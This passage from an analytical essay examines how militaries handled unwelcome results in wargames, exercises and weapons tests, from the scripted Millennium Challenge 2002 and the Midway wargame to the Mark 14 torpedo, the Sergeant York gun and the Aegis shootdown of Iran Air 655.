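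Cash knew the attack was coming because he could see both sides. He said that Blue's commander sensed it but that the staff, who were using operational net assessment, had no idea, and he concluded that the assessment had “obviously” failed. Van Riper recorded two warnings that Blue missed. An intelligence summary of 15 July described signs that Red was training to hit a valuable American ship with several weapons at nearly the same moment, and on 26 July Red flew a rehearsal over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it would use in the attack. The failure to foresee the attack is a much firmer finding than the number of ships lost, because both sides reported it and it does not depend on how the simulation modelled missiles.

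The control group's ruling had little to do with either kind of evidence. Van Riper quotes its basis as the “minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise”. Nate Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, gives another reason, that an adjudicator thought the attack would not have happened in a real war. Either reason could justify restoring the fleet, but the controllers ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, a result that neither the simulation nor the expert had produced. Van Riper wrote that the rulings continued to differ from the models in similar ways throughout the exercise, for air and land forces as well.

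### The exercise director takes over Red

Blue next had to land troops by force. Real paratroops and marines were waiting to do so at American training ranges, but in the simulation Blue had not yet destroyed enough of Red's defences. On 29 July the exercise director began giving operational guidance to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, gave up command and stayed on as an adviser for the remaining 17 days.

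Van Riper's memorandum reproduces messages from that day. One lists Red's air-defence launchers and coastal missiles and sets out a two-phase plan. In the first phase, some launchers would switch on their radars, revealing their positions, and absorb Blue's expected strikes. If this did not work, the controllers would “turn 'em off” in the second phase, over two hours in the middle of the night. Under this plan Blue could not fail, since the controllers would remove any launcher that survived its attacks. A later message noted that a site called Ajo was still active near the paratroops' route and would probably have to be switched off. Staff were also adjusting troop numbers at the objectives to get the force ratios they wanted for the live training.

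Zenko adds that the control group forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft. Yet the Air Force general who led the air component said afterwards that stealth aircraft had managed to “kick down the door” of Red's air defences, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*. Blue's strikes may well have destroyed some launchers fairly, since the messages list a few as already destroyed. But the exercise provides very little evidence for the general's claim after 29 July, because controllers were telling the defenders when to turn on their radars.

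The control group refused to let Red use chemical weapons, and officials gave three different reasons. On 29 July Van Riper said that Red would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The director replied that this did not fit the personality written for Red's commander, although Van Riper believed the profile clearly included it. When Red asked again on 1 August, it was told that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. In September Kernan told reporters that there had been no time for Blue to wait for the chemicals to clear. Any of these reasons might justify a refusal, and Kernan's is the most persuasive, but an analyst who read only one would misunderstand why Red never used its strongest weapon.

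By 5 August Blue was planning to retake four disputed islands but could not assemble enough force to attack them all. The control group told Red to script the surrender of two. Van Riper gave three possible explanations for Blue's difficulty: the designers had made Red too strong, operational net assessment had failed to show Blue where to concentrate its forces, or the simulation had left Red with more troops than would really have survived. He did not choose between them, and because the surrender was scripted, the exercise could continue without anyone determining which was correct.

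Scripting also helped Blue find its enemy. Red put its commander's location into the simulation on 1 August, and Blue's sensors could not find him. From 5 August staff scripted his location each day, until Blue killed him in a planned raid on 9 August. An earlier raid on a terrorist group is more directly relevant to judging the concepts. At a review on 1 August, Blue's commander praised the plan for it as an example of what operational net assessment could do. According to Van Riper, the intelligence came directly from a special operations cell in the control group, and staff later worked backwards to connect the raid to the assessment's database. In September Cash told reporters that operational net assessment had persuaded the commander to send special forces after a few individuals instead of using a much larger conventional force. If he meant this raid, he was crediting the concept with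 information that the controllers had supplied.

### The command's defence

Kernan argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as though it were an exercise. The event was both, and its live part had to keep to a schedule. Because of the war in Afghanistan, the command had its C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, so Kernan could not delay the landing or move it. He later told Zenko, “I had to do the forcible entry piece.” A real commander facing intact air defences or a cloud of nerve agent would have waited or landed somewhere else.

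Van Riper's own evidence supports him. In one of the messages of 29 July, a member of the control staff wrote that Blue was "up against a real world event which drives the sims". The message predates any public dispute about the exercise, so it is unlikely to be an excuse made up for reporters. It also makes it less likely that the controllers intervened to rescue a favoured concept.

The live schedule justifies restoring the fleet. About a fifth of the forces were training live, according to Jones, and many of them could not have continued realistically without it. But the schedule does not justify the ruling that four ships were lost, because the control group could have entered the expert's figures as the result of 27 July, recorded a reset and continued with the same fleet. The 36 hours of aircraft time did not require the surrender on 5 August either, since the land assault had taken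 place on 30 July. By 5 August the main pressure was to finish on time.

Kernan said he preferred to test concepts in simulation, where controllers can stop, change the settings and run an event again until they have all the data they need. Rerunning the 27 July attack that way, with the fleet over the horizon and its defences working, would have needed no paratroops or C-17s, and would have shown how much of Red's success came from the modelling errors. Neither general told reporters that anyone had done this.

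Some of the bitterness came from what the command had promised. Before the event, Kernan had described it as free play in which the opposing force could win. In September he said he wished he had not used the phrase, because all training has limits. This is true, but Van Riper objected to limits that changed after Red had won a battle. Cash complained that Van Riper's report treated the opposing force and a red team as the same thing. Cash said he himself wanted concepts to fail and worked hard to make them fail. Van Riper had tried to do a red team's job from a position designed for an opposing force.

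### Where the findings went

The exercise was well recorded. A computer system collected data from the simulations as they ran, and Cash said his staff had documented everything, including the modelling faults, and reviewed the concepts every day. But afterwards, about 200 analysts had more data than they could handle.

The public first heard of the dispute when someone leaked one of Van Riper's emails to the *Army Times*. Officials responded at press conferences by stressing that every major concept had been validated, according to Zenko. In a newspaper report carried by Dawn, other officers would not describe the damage to the fleet or say whether play had restarted, because parts of the event were classified. But when a reporter said at the September press conference that Red had sunk the fleet, Kernan replied, “True, it was.”

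Kernan also said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. The command held back effects-based operations and operational net assessment, the two whose benefits Van Riper said he could not see. This is the best evidence that the command had not simply decided to approve everything. But Kernan attributed the delay to the concepts' immaturity. He called effects-based operations a sound concept that needed refinement and expected it to become American doctrine.

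The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, heard short presentations on the results and did not examine how the command had designed or run the event. Its members praised several products, including a small team of specialists that had quickly turned one service's headquarters into a joint one. They were not convinced that the event had added much to what was known about effects-based operations, and they had trouble understanding what operational net assessment was. They also could not tell how far the event had included threats to American access to the region. Red's attack on the fleet, the most dramatic moment of the three weeks, was such a threat, but the presentations had not made this clear. The Board complained that the presenters had mixed results with opinions, and advised them to begin with what had happened in the fight, "good/bad/ugly". It also called for aggressive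 and competent red teams at every stage of developing a concept.

In the Navy's report, published in April 2003, a timeline marks the carrier group and the amphibious group as “hit” on 27 July. It also lists some of the ships that sank in the simulation during the exercise, including three destroyers. Gallup and colleagues warned that analysts of the Navy's experiments could not see enough of the simulation to know why events turned out as they did. For instance, they could not tell which weapon the model had used to calculate a hit. This makes the argument about the ships hard to settle from the published record.

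U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* opens by calling the event the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's concepts to date. Yet it also concedes Van Riper's main point, stating in a passage Zenko quotes that the control group limited Red's free play “to the point where the end state was scripted”, which ensured Blue's victory. The report acknowledges that the early changes to the rules may have given Blue an advantage. Jones found that it calls the loss of the carrier group only “moderately unsuccessful”. The public waited about a decade to read the report. Jones dates the release to 2012, while Zenko gives 2010 in one place and ten years after the event in another.

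Van Riper's memorandum took much longer to be released. He gave six copies to the command's senior leaders and told Zenko he never received a response. Kernan said in September 2002 that he had read it, that Van Riper himself had classified it as secret, and that releasing anything before he had briefed the defence secretary would be unprofessional. Jones, then at the National Security Archive (2024), a non-profit group that seeks the release of government records, read about the memorandum in the old *Army Times* article and requested it in 2013. Five government bodies reviewed the request, and Jones received a partly censored copy eleven years later. He has appealed against the cuts. Van Riper told him that the Pentagon could have released the censored version the day after he wrote the memorandum.

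The clearest response came from Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, the losing Blue commander, who told Zenko that Red had “sunk my damn navy” and that everyone had learned from it. Bell estimated that he later set up at least 20 red teams in his commands in Europe and Korea. But he had learned by being beaten, and officers who had not been there had to rely on newspapers. Van Riper told Jones that some of the lessons participants learned “were never shared”.

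### What the memorandum can establish

Van Riper was a known sceptic of the concepts before the event, had a grievance from the year before, and wrote the memorandum two weeks after losing control of his own side. He called its judgements subjective. His account is still strong evidence of what the control group told Red to do, because he quotes dated messages and the command's report supports what he says about the scripting. He also accepted that some of his complaints were minor, judging that the confusion over the night rules had a minimal effect on the assessment and that the lack of independent journalists in the scenario mattered little.

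He is a much less reliable source on what Blue was doing. He had no access to Blue's information, and staff had removed Blue's true positions from his screens, both to keep play fair. For example, he criticised Blue for making almost no attempt to influence Red's troops or public. After play ended, members of the control group told him that Blue had made many such attempts, but that for some reason nobody had passed them on to Red.

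Van Riper also cannot establish motive. He told Zenko that the event was “a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove”, but in the memorandum he claimed only that the result was “preordained” from at least 31 July. That claim fits the command's admission that scripting increased as the event went on. It also fits a simpler explanation, that controllers with a fixed date for the landing removed one obstacle after another. In the persuasion models, a sponsor designs a test to get a decision it wants. Here the command chose favourable conditions at the start, but many of the later changes look improvised.

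Millennium Challenge 2002 did not test an autonomous weapon. The closest thing to one was the model of the ships' self-defence systems, which attacked civilian traffic. Kernan dismissed this behaviour, saying “that wouldn't happen”, and he was probably right, since the model was built for the open sea. Switching it off kept the exercise going, but it also left the simulated ships less able to defend themselves and gave the command a reason to doubt their losses. If a real autonomous weapon attacked civilian traffic in a test, that would be one of the most important findings the test could produce, and the controllers would need to find out whether the weapon's software or the simulation was at fault before they turned anything off.

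The Navy tried out autonomous sensors, and its analysts reported their failures openly. Gallup and colleagues list unattended ground sensors whose performance was still in dispute months later, and submarine-detecting sensors that were designed to stay still but that the Navy had mounted on robotic watercraft. They concluded that the trials had not even produced good data for improving the equipment, because nobody had tested it properly beforehand. They also rejected others' argument that equipment can fail in an experiment without putting the concept at risk, because they believed that people cannot learn whether an idea works by using faulty equipment.

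## Other wargames and large exercises compared

Millennium Challenge may have been an unlucky exception, so this section compares it with other wargames and exercises whose results embarrassed the armed forces involved. Some of those forces let the result stand. The events differ in who ran them, whether the enemy side could win, who ruled on the results, who heard about them and what changed afterwards.

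| Event | Who ran it | Could the enemy side win? | Who ruled on results | Who heard | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese games before Midway, 1942 | Combined Fleet staff | Only until the chief umpire stepped in | The fleet's chief of staff | Officers at the table | Nothing on record |
| US Fleet Problems, 1923–40 | US Navy | Yes | Umpires | Up to hundreds of officers | Carrier tactics, slowly |
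| US National Training Center, from 1981 | US Army | Yes, and it usually does | Lasers and observers | The visiting unit, then Army schools | Units' own training; many Army-wide faults recurred |
| Chinese exercises at Zhurihe, from 2014 | Chinese army | Yes | Laser equipment, under an organiser from an army college | The whole country, through state media | Tougher and less predictable exercises |
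| Revived US Fleet Problems, from about 2016 | US Pacific Fleet | Yes | The fleet's own red team | Commanders and tactics writers | Manuals and procedures |

### One witness to the Midway games

The most famous story of a reversed result comes from Japan. From 1 to 4 May 1942, a month before the Battle of Midway, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku gathered his senior commanders aboard the battleship *Yamato* to wargame the coming operation. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran the game as chief umpire. The officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway Island against the Japanese carriers. An umpire threw two dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* stayed sunk but returned in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji, according to the Naval War College Museum's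 *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). In the real battle, American aircraft destroyed both ships and a third carrier on the first day.

*Battle of Midway*, from the US Naval History and Heritage Command, gives a neater version, in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what the American commander later did, with results close to the real ones, and an umpire ruled those actions “impossible”. The museum's account doesn't fit this version well, because its bombers flew from the island, whereas dive bombers from American carriers did the damage in the battle. Large bombers from Midway did attack the Japanese carriers, almost as in the game, but they dropped dozens of bombs without hitting a ship.

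The museum's curator, Rob Doane, thinks Ugaki's ruling was sound, because bombers flying level at high altitude could rarely hit a moving warship. That is a good reason to throw out nine hits. But according to Doane, Ugaki's reasons at the time were that the Americans would not be so aggressive and that the carriers could defend themselves, and the battle disproved both. A correct ruling about the bombs also left open whether the Americans could surprise the carriers in some other way. A second run with dive bombers would have addressed that, but there is no sign that anyone tried one.

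All of this comes from the memory of Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the *Akagi*'s air group and was the only participant to describe Ugaki's ruling. No records of the game survive. Fuchida also recalled that few of the players had time to study the plan, and that Ugaki often set aside the umpires' decisions. He published his account in 1951, for Japanese readers who were angry with their wartime leaders. Historians have since caught him in several errors, including a false claim to have attended the Japanese surrender. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, who wrote a standard history of the battle, still dismiss the game as “four days of scripted silliness”. They may be right, but the evidence is far weaker than it is for Millennium Challenge, where Van Riper could quote dated messages from the control staff.

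### The Fleet Problems

The US Navy left a much fuller record. Between 1923 and 1940 it held 21 Fleet Problems, mock campaigns at sea that ended each year's training, and *To Train the Fleet for War* (Nofi, 2010) describes each one. The Navy split its fleet into two or more forces, one of which usually stood in for Japan. It did not have enough ships for every role, so four destroyers might count as twenty, and the *Langley*, its small first carrier, often represented a much larger force. Crews simulated gunfire with searchlights and fireworks, and umpires decided who had damaged whom. Torpedo hits were especially hard to judge until the Navy introduced dummy torpedoes, and even the dummies could not reveal that many real torpedoes would fail to explode.

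Captains had plenty of room to argue or cheat under such rules, yet cheating was rare, according to The Tides of History's *Book Review* (2020) of Nofi's work. Each problem ended in a critique that usually lasted several days and sometimes drew hundreds of officers, who then wrote recommendations for the Navy. A losing admiral could dispute the result there but could hardly keep it quiet. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of the same history notes that promotion was slow and few people left the service. Many officers who heard one year's critique would therefore have attended the next and noticed if the same failure happened again.

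The Navy did not always act on exercise results, even when its officers discussed them openly. In 1929 aircraft from the carrier *Saratoga* surprised the defenders of the Panama Canal, and in 1932 aircraft from the *Lexington* carried out a mock attack on Pearl Harbor. The historian Marcus Jones (2026) found in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* that the official evaluations treated both successes cautiously and dwelt on shortcomings in how the carriers had operated. As late as 1939, guidance from Admiral Ernest King warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. During the war, the Navy sent its carriers to Guadalcanal singly or in loose pairs, with no common doctrine for defending them, and lost two in the campaign. In March 1943, months after the battles, King's staff issued bulletins on what had gone wrong.

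*Testing American Sea Power* (Felker, 2013) challenges the usual belief that the Navy rigidly followed Alfred Thayer Mahan, who had taught that battle fleets decide wars. Marcus Jones thinks officers' preference for battleships affected how they read the results, but he also defends their caution. They had limited money and little evidence about what a future war would be like, and King's worry that carriers were vulnerable while launching and recovering aircraft was reasonable. A mock raid shows that aircraft can arrive unseen, but it provides much less evidence about what their bombs would do or whether the carrier would survive a counterattack.

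Admiral Scott Swift revived the Fleet Problems as commander of the US Pacific Fleet, and described them in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Fleet Problems Offer Opportunities* (2018). Ships preparing to deploy had a tight schedule of tasks, and staff feared that an enemy free to choose its own moves would take up time the ships needed for certification. Two of Swift's officers suggested holding the Fleet Problems after the ships had sailed, when the crews were already certified and a loss wouldn't delay anything. Swift told commanders that he expected failure, and he judged them on the mission, so a carrier group that sank every enemy submarine but never launched its air strike had lost.

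At one planning session, staff were discussing a tactic that the fleet used routinely in exercises when somebody said, “Sir, you know we can't actually do that.” Some in the room agreed and others did not, so Swift made the tactic the subject of a Fleet Problem. Doctrine in one area turned out to have removed the means to carry out tactics in another. Nobody had noticed because the fleet had never tried the whole task together at sea.

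These events also let people who could correct failures see them directly. More than a dozen observers came from the training staff and the centres that write the Navy's tactics, and one of them annotated a draft tactical memorandum on board a carrier during the fight. However, Swift was describing his own project, and he gives no count of wins, losses or corrections. The red team also moderated its actions so that crews could complete their required training. And the ships used only equipment already in service, so a Fleet Problem of this kind would not reveal a fault in an autonomous vessel until the Navy had bought the vessel.

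### The National Training Center

Since 1981, units have gone to the US Army's National Training Center in the Californian desert to fight a resident opposing force, which in the 1980s consisted of about 1,500 soldiers playing a Soviet regiment. Each visit included 14 days of exercises. Lasers on weapons and vehicles registered hits at once, cameras and radio recordings captured the rest, and 126 observers followed the action. The opposing force fights repeatedly on its home ground and usually wins, so defeat is common for visiting commanders.

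After each battle, the observers led the unit through an after-action review, using the recordings to discuss what had happened and why. A commander can dispute an umpire's opinion more easily than a recording of the battle. The unit went home with videotapes of the reviews, maps of its movements and a diagnosis of its weaknesses. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) reports that the review had by then become the Army's primary method of giving feedback after unit exercises, and that other services were adopting it.

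The Army had promised Congress that the centre would provide good training and also data to measure the effectiveness of its units, weapons and tactics. It spent more than $385 million developing the centre, including about $76 million on instruments to collect the data. GAO's *Army Training* (1986) found that this effort had failed. The instruments lost track of vehicles in valleys and trenches, missed some shots and hits, and showed working vehicles as destroyed. The Army office responsible for drawing lessons judged that the digital tapes had negligible value for analysis, and the Army had still not decided which data it needed. Battalions could use the recordings to see where they had gone wrong, but the recordings were not good enough to assess whether a weapon was effective. In 1985 units were still having trouble in many of the same areas as in 1981.

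Seven years later, GAO's *Army Training* (1993) traced one problem from discovery to correction. In August 1988, an American tank on a firing range in Germany accidentally hit two American infantry vehicles, causing several casualties. The head of the Army's training command ordered a study of the National Training Center, which found that units there were also “destroying” their own side's vehicles with lasers. In February 1989 the Army issued a plan that covered six areas and assigned tasks to specific organisations. GAO found that those organisations either did not do the work or kept no record of doing it, and the problems continued through 1990. That December, as war with Iraq approached, the Army issued a second plan with the same six areas and two more. It carried out this plan more vigorously, and later data showed improvement.

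The training centre had provoked the failure, and analysts had recorded and explained it. Nobody had hidden the finding, but the schools that received it could choose whether to use it. In 1988 senior officers had also approved a ranked list of 28 recurring problems, but nobody ever put the plan into effect. Officials could not tell the auditors why, because everyone involved had moved to other posts and left no records. Staff at the Army's engineering school needed several days to find a copy of another plan they were supposed to be carrying out. The interwar Navy would have been less prone to this kind of forgetting because its officers stayed for years.

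Army officials replied that some faults will always come back, because each year brings new soldiers and some tasks are hard. That is a reasonable answer for map-reading or digging defences, but not for a software fault, which training new operators does not remove. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1999) reported that the Army was still not getting the full benefit of its training centres, 18 years after the first opened.

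### Publicised defeats at Zhurihe and Hedgehog

Until 2014, ordinary Chinese army units took turns playing the enemy in exercises (called Blue in China, where Red is the home side). Their job was to delay Red, and an officer who defeated a well-connected general's unit could ruin his own career (Li 2015, *The Wolves of Zhurihe*). *The Evolution of the PLA's Red-Blue Exercises* (Logan 2017) cites Chinese military reports that Red often received important information about Blue and that planners designed scenarios so that Red would always win.

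In 2014 the Chinese army made one brigade, the 195th, its permanent enemy force at Zhurihe, a training base in Inner Mongolia. From 31 May to 28 July, leading brigades from across the country came to fight it. Li lists six contests, five of them defeats for the visitors and one a win or draw, while Logan gives six defeats and one win. The difference seems to come from a seventh brigade, which Li thinks the army may have used only for a rehearsal. Most of the visiting brigades lost 30–50% of their strength before they met the enemy force, and some had lost up to 70% by the end. The one partial success came when a captain led a makeshift battalion after all the more senior commanders had been killed in the exercise's simulated fighting. By April 2016 the enemy brigade had won 31 contests and lost two.

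The army protected the winners by forbidding recriminations against them and encouraging reports of defeat, which the state press eagerly repeated. President Xi Jinping had personally approved the exercise as part of his campaign for more realistic training, so reporting a humiliating defeat supported his policy and took less courage than reporting that the visiting brigades were in good shape.

The contests behind the 31 to 2 record may also have been unfair. The visitors came under simulated air, chemical and nuclear attack throughout, and in 2014 the enemy had complete control of the air and far better reconnaissance. When one side almost always wins an exercise, the score reveals little. A unit can learn from the details of how it lost, but the public reports contain few of them. The results became more informative in 2016, when the organisers chose the visiting units at random instead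 of relying on superiors' recommendations, and tested them in defence as well as attack. Most contests still involved only one service.

Several of the losing brigades had China's newest tanks, while the enemy brigade drove obsolete ones. The main organiser blamed the defeats on weak command, poor cooperation between units and an inability to use the new equipment well. He may have been right, but all three explanations place the fault with the soldiers and their training. Nobody seems to have publicly blamed any of the equipment.

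A defeat also made the news in 2025, when Ukrainian drone operators playing the enemy in the Hedgehog exercise in Estonia reportedly overwhelmed NATO units. The Ukrainians had recent experience of drone warfare, and their careers did not depend on the officers they were fighting. How much their success proves depends on the umpires' estimate of how many of the drones that reached a vehicle would have been lost to jamming, missed or failed to explode in a real war. Too low an estimate would inflate the result, just as the dice did on the *Yamato*. NATO armies could settle part of this by flying the same drones against real jammers and wrecked vehicles.

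### Results that nobody can find

Exercises with thousands of troops are difficult to conceal, but a wargame may involve only a few people around a table for an afternoon. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) examined the games that the Pentagon used between 2017 and 2021 for analysis rather than teaching. No single office oversaw them all. The organisation that wanted a game normally paid for it, chose who would run it, received the report and decided how to use the results.

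Officials told GAO that any game can be vulnerable to bias, for example if the designer builds in a foregone conclusion. Some in-house teams answered to the sponsor and might want to spare it embarrassment, while contractors had a financial reason to please it. Staff at one command suspected that an aerospace company had used a game to suggest buying its own systems. Teams at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory said they could resist such pressure because they were outside their sponsors' chain of command. But the college could meet only about 40% of demand for its games, and several organisations sent requests they could not meet to outside research centres and contractors. This evidence comes from interviews, some with people who compete for the same work, and GAO did not estimate how many games were biased.

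The audit has stronger evidence about what happened to the reports. In 2015 the Pentagon set up a central repository for wargame information. Contributing was voluntary, except for games paid for by one special fund. The repository could hold nothing classified above secret, which excluded the most sensitive games. Several officials who ran wargames for the services had never heard of it, and others thought it had closed. The Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff each had or were building separate systems, with no regular exchange between them. GAO concluded that some results therefore went “completely unrecorded” and others never left the organisation that had produced them. A designer planning a game about drone swarms could not be sure of finding out whether another command had already lost a similar one.

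The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations. As of December 2025, GAO listed three as complete, all about education and qualifications for people who run wargames. The seven still open included every recommendation on sharing results and on the risks of relying on outside providers. The Marine Corps had gone further on its own, planning to publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days.

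Officials also told GAO that nobody should base a major decision on a single game, because games do not predict what will happen. This is sensible, and it would have been a fair reply to anyone who treated the dice rolls aboard the *Yamato* as a prediction. But it also gives sponsors a respectable reason to ignore any game they dislike. Running a series of games solves this problem only if somebody keeps the results of all of them.

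### Which exercises become famous

People remember the Midway game because Japan lost the battle. Suppose that umpires overturn results in 100 games and are right to do so in 80. If writers look for examples only after a disaster, they will find mostly the other 20 and conclude that umpires who overturn results are nearly always wrong. Writers also use hindsight when they single out the mock raid on Pearl Harbor from among 21 Fleet Problems. The Navy also used those exercises to practise refuelling at sea and landing troops, which it needed throughout the Pacific war, but that training makes a less interesting story.

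Secrecy and self-interest distort the sample further. The revived Fleet Problems had run more than six times over two years before anyone discussed them in public. Some defeats become known because publicity suits somebody. *An Object Lesson to the Country* (Peeks, 2021) describes a US fleet exercise in the summer of 1915 whose designers used an unrealistic scenario to try to embarrass the Secretary of the Navy and force the government to expand the fleet. Zhurihe served the Chinese leadership in a similar way. When suppression is complete, there is no case to study. These biases push in different directions, so nobody can work out from the famous examples how often armed forces suppress bad news.

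The cases can still show how some unwelcome findings escaped suppression. The enemy side usually had its own commander and a real chance of winning, and in the strongest examples playing the enemy was its permanent job. Losing had few consequences for the losers, either because everyone lost (as in California), the leadership had forbidden reprisals (as at Zhurihe) or the ships already had their certificates. Many people also learned the result quickly, before anyone could soften it. These conditions were not enough to get a problem fixed. The Army's friendly-fire plan had all of them and still made no progress until a war was about to start.

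These arrangements would benefit autonomous systems less than they benefit soldiers, because almost all of these exercises evaluated people. The National Training Center also tried to evaluate weapons but could not collect reliable data, and at Zhurihe the army blamed the crews. If a drone boat went astray in such an exercise, the review would probably describe its operators' mistakes candidly but, without the boat's logs, reveal very little about its software.

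## Automated weapons before AI: what tests and combat showed

When a weapon fails in combat or kills the wrong people, investigators may get the logs, wreckage and design papers that exercise reviewers usually lack. They can then compare what happened with what testers already knew. This comparison is possible for four American weapons: a torpedo, an anti-aircraft gun and two air-defence systems. None used machine learning, but each automated a judgement that a crew would otherwise have made, such as when to set off a warhead or whether an object on the radar was a missile.

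### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Its secret exploder, the Mark 6, was supposed to detect a steel hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead underneath the ship, where one explosion could break the keel. Combat revealed three faults. The torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than set, the magnetic exploder sometimes went off early, and the contact exploder often failed on a direct hit.

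In May 1926 the Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, fired two torpedoes with the new exploder at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding and the other sank it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, both were Mark 10s, an older model. The Bureau of Ordnance, which developed the Navy's weapons, declared the programme a success on the basis of these two shots, according to *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011). The bureau never again tried to sink a ship with the exploder before the war.

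The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* offers the partial defence that the Bureau later accepted the same 50% success rate when it put another new device, the proximity fuze, into production. But two shots are too few to establish a success rate. An exploder that worked nine times in ten would succeed exactly once in two shots 18% of the time, and so would one that worked only one time in ten.

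The depth fault stayed hidden because the recorder Newport used to check the torpedo's depth had the same error as the torpedo's own depth control. Both relied on water pressure measured at badly chosen points on the torpedo, so their readings matched. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, and when the holes showed a different depth from the recorder, its staff believed the recorder. Fleet exercises rarely helped reveal the fault, because crews set practice torpedoes to run under the target ship to avoid damaging it, and nobody checked how far under they went.

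One exercise did expose the fault. In 1938 destroyers practising off Coronado, California, found that half their torpedoes did not work properly, and many surfaced with mud on their noses, although the water was 90 feet deep. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of rough handling and poor maintenance than to the mud. The crews had provoked, noticed and reported the failure, but the finding was lost when the investigator judged its cause.

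The Bureau repeated this mistake in wartime. In January 1942, after submarine captains had complained, it sent a team to Pearl Harbor. An officer on the submarine command's staff recalled that the team's leader set a torpedo's gyroscope backwards during the inspection and found no fault in the crews' procedures, but still blamed them in his report. That June, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, had torpedoes fired through fishing nets and found that they ran 11 feet too deep on average. By then, submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat. The Bureau replied that Lockwood's crews had not balanced the torpedoes properly. He repeated the test and got the same result, and the Bureau conceded the error on 1 August.

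Correcting the depth exposed the next fault, because torpedoes now passed close enough to ships for the magnetic exploder to go off early. Captains thought this happened on about 10% of shots, while the Bureau estimated from combat reports that it happened on no more than 2%. A premature explosion seen through a periscope could look like a hit. In July 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his crews to disable the magnetic feature.

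The submarines now depended on the contact exploder. On 24 July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker, and none of those fired after the first two salvoes exploded. The captain kept his last torpedo for inspection. Lockwood, by then at Pearl Harbor, had others fired at an underwater cliff, and his staff dropped warheads without explosive onto steel plates from a height of 90 feet. They found that a square hit jammed the firing pin but a glancing blow let it work, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. A few weeks earlier, official figures had shown only nine contact exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots, presumably because many captains had recorded duds as misses.

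The Navy fixed the last of the faults in October 1943, almost two years into the war. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* attributes the delay partly to small pre-war budgets for realistic testing and training. Secrecy also contributed. Until 1941 the Bureau hid the exploder from the fleet and issued torpedoes with a look-alike without the magnetic part, so the people best placed to find its faults could not use it. Germany, Britain and Italy had already developed magnetic exploders.

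### The Sergeant York gun

The US Army developed the Sergeant York to protect its tanks from aircraft and helicopters. It was a pair of 40 mm guns on an old tank chassis, with a radar and a computer that ranked targets and aimed the guns. People remember it mainly for two press stories. In one, the guns swung towards a stand full of visiting officers at a 1982 demonstration. In the other, the radar locked on to a latrine fan. Both are plausible. A turning fan reflects radar somewhat as a helicopter's rotor does, so the latrine incident would have been a useful finding if somebody had kept the radar data and repeated the trial. Without such a record, the stories are weak evidence of how often the gun chose the wrong target.

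The case against the gun does not depend on them. The Army tested it in 1985, and the Pentagon's new test office concluded that it was better than the older gun but could not protect troops adequately and was out of order too often. Soviet helicopters could also fire missiles from beyond its range. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, cancelled it that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. The finding therefore passed through all six steps, although it led to a cancellation instead of a fix and came only after the Army had started buying production guns.

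GAO listed the gun among ten weapons it could have examined for *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988) but chose six others, so the report does not settle the arguments about the gun. One of the six was Aquila, an Army reconnaissance drone. In its operational test, crews often could not launch the drone, and it had difficulty detecting targets. Two contractor technicians who were there to collect data repeatedly got involved in the trial despite warnings, and one entered the crew's area during a mission to give advice. The failures in such a trial are more informative than the successes, because the crew had help it would not have in a war.

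### Aegis and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of Iranian speedboats attacking merchant ships. Its crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's automated air-defence system.

The official inquiry, the Fogarty report, established that Aegis had given the crew accurate data showing the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards the ship. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) sets out several explanations.

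One is the display, which showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to work out the trend by comparing successive readings in their heads or on paper, and they had only four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire. They may also have misread the shrinking distance to the aircraft as its altitude.

Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway offered another explanation, reconstructing how Aegis may have renumbered the aircraft. The airliner began as track 4474. Aegis then matched it with track 4131, which another American ship had entered, and reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received accurate figures for the Navy aircraft, which was descending, instead of the airliner. Aegis gave no alert when it changed the numbers.

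The Navy and Congress emphasised a psychological explanation called scenario fulfilment, in which people who expect an attack interpret the evidence to match that expectation. The data were accurate under all of these explanations, so nobody could have determined from a finding that Aegis had worked whether to change the display, the numbering or the training. Ding counted more than 70 references to the ship's captain in the Fogarty report and none to RCA, the company that built Aegis. This is a crude measure, since an inquiry can criticise a display without naming its maker, but it fits a pattern of investigators concentrating on the crew.

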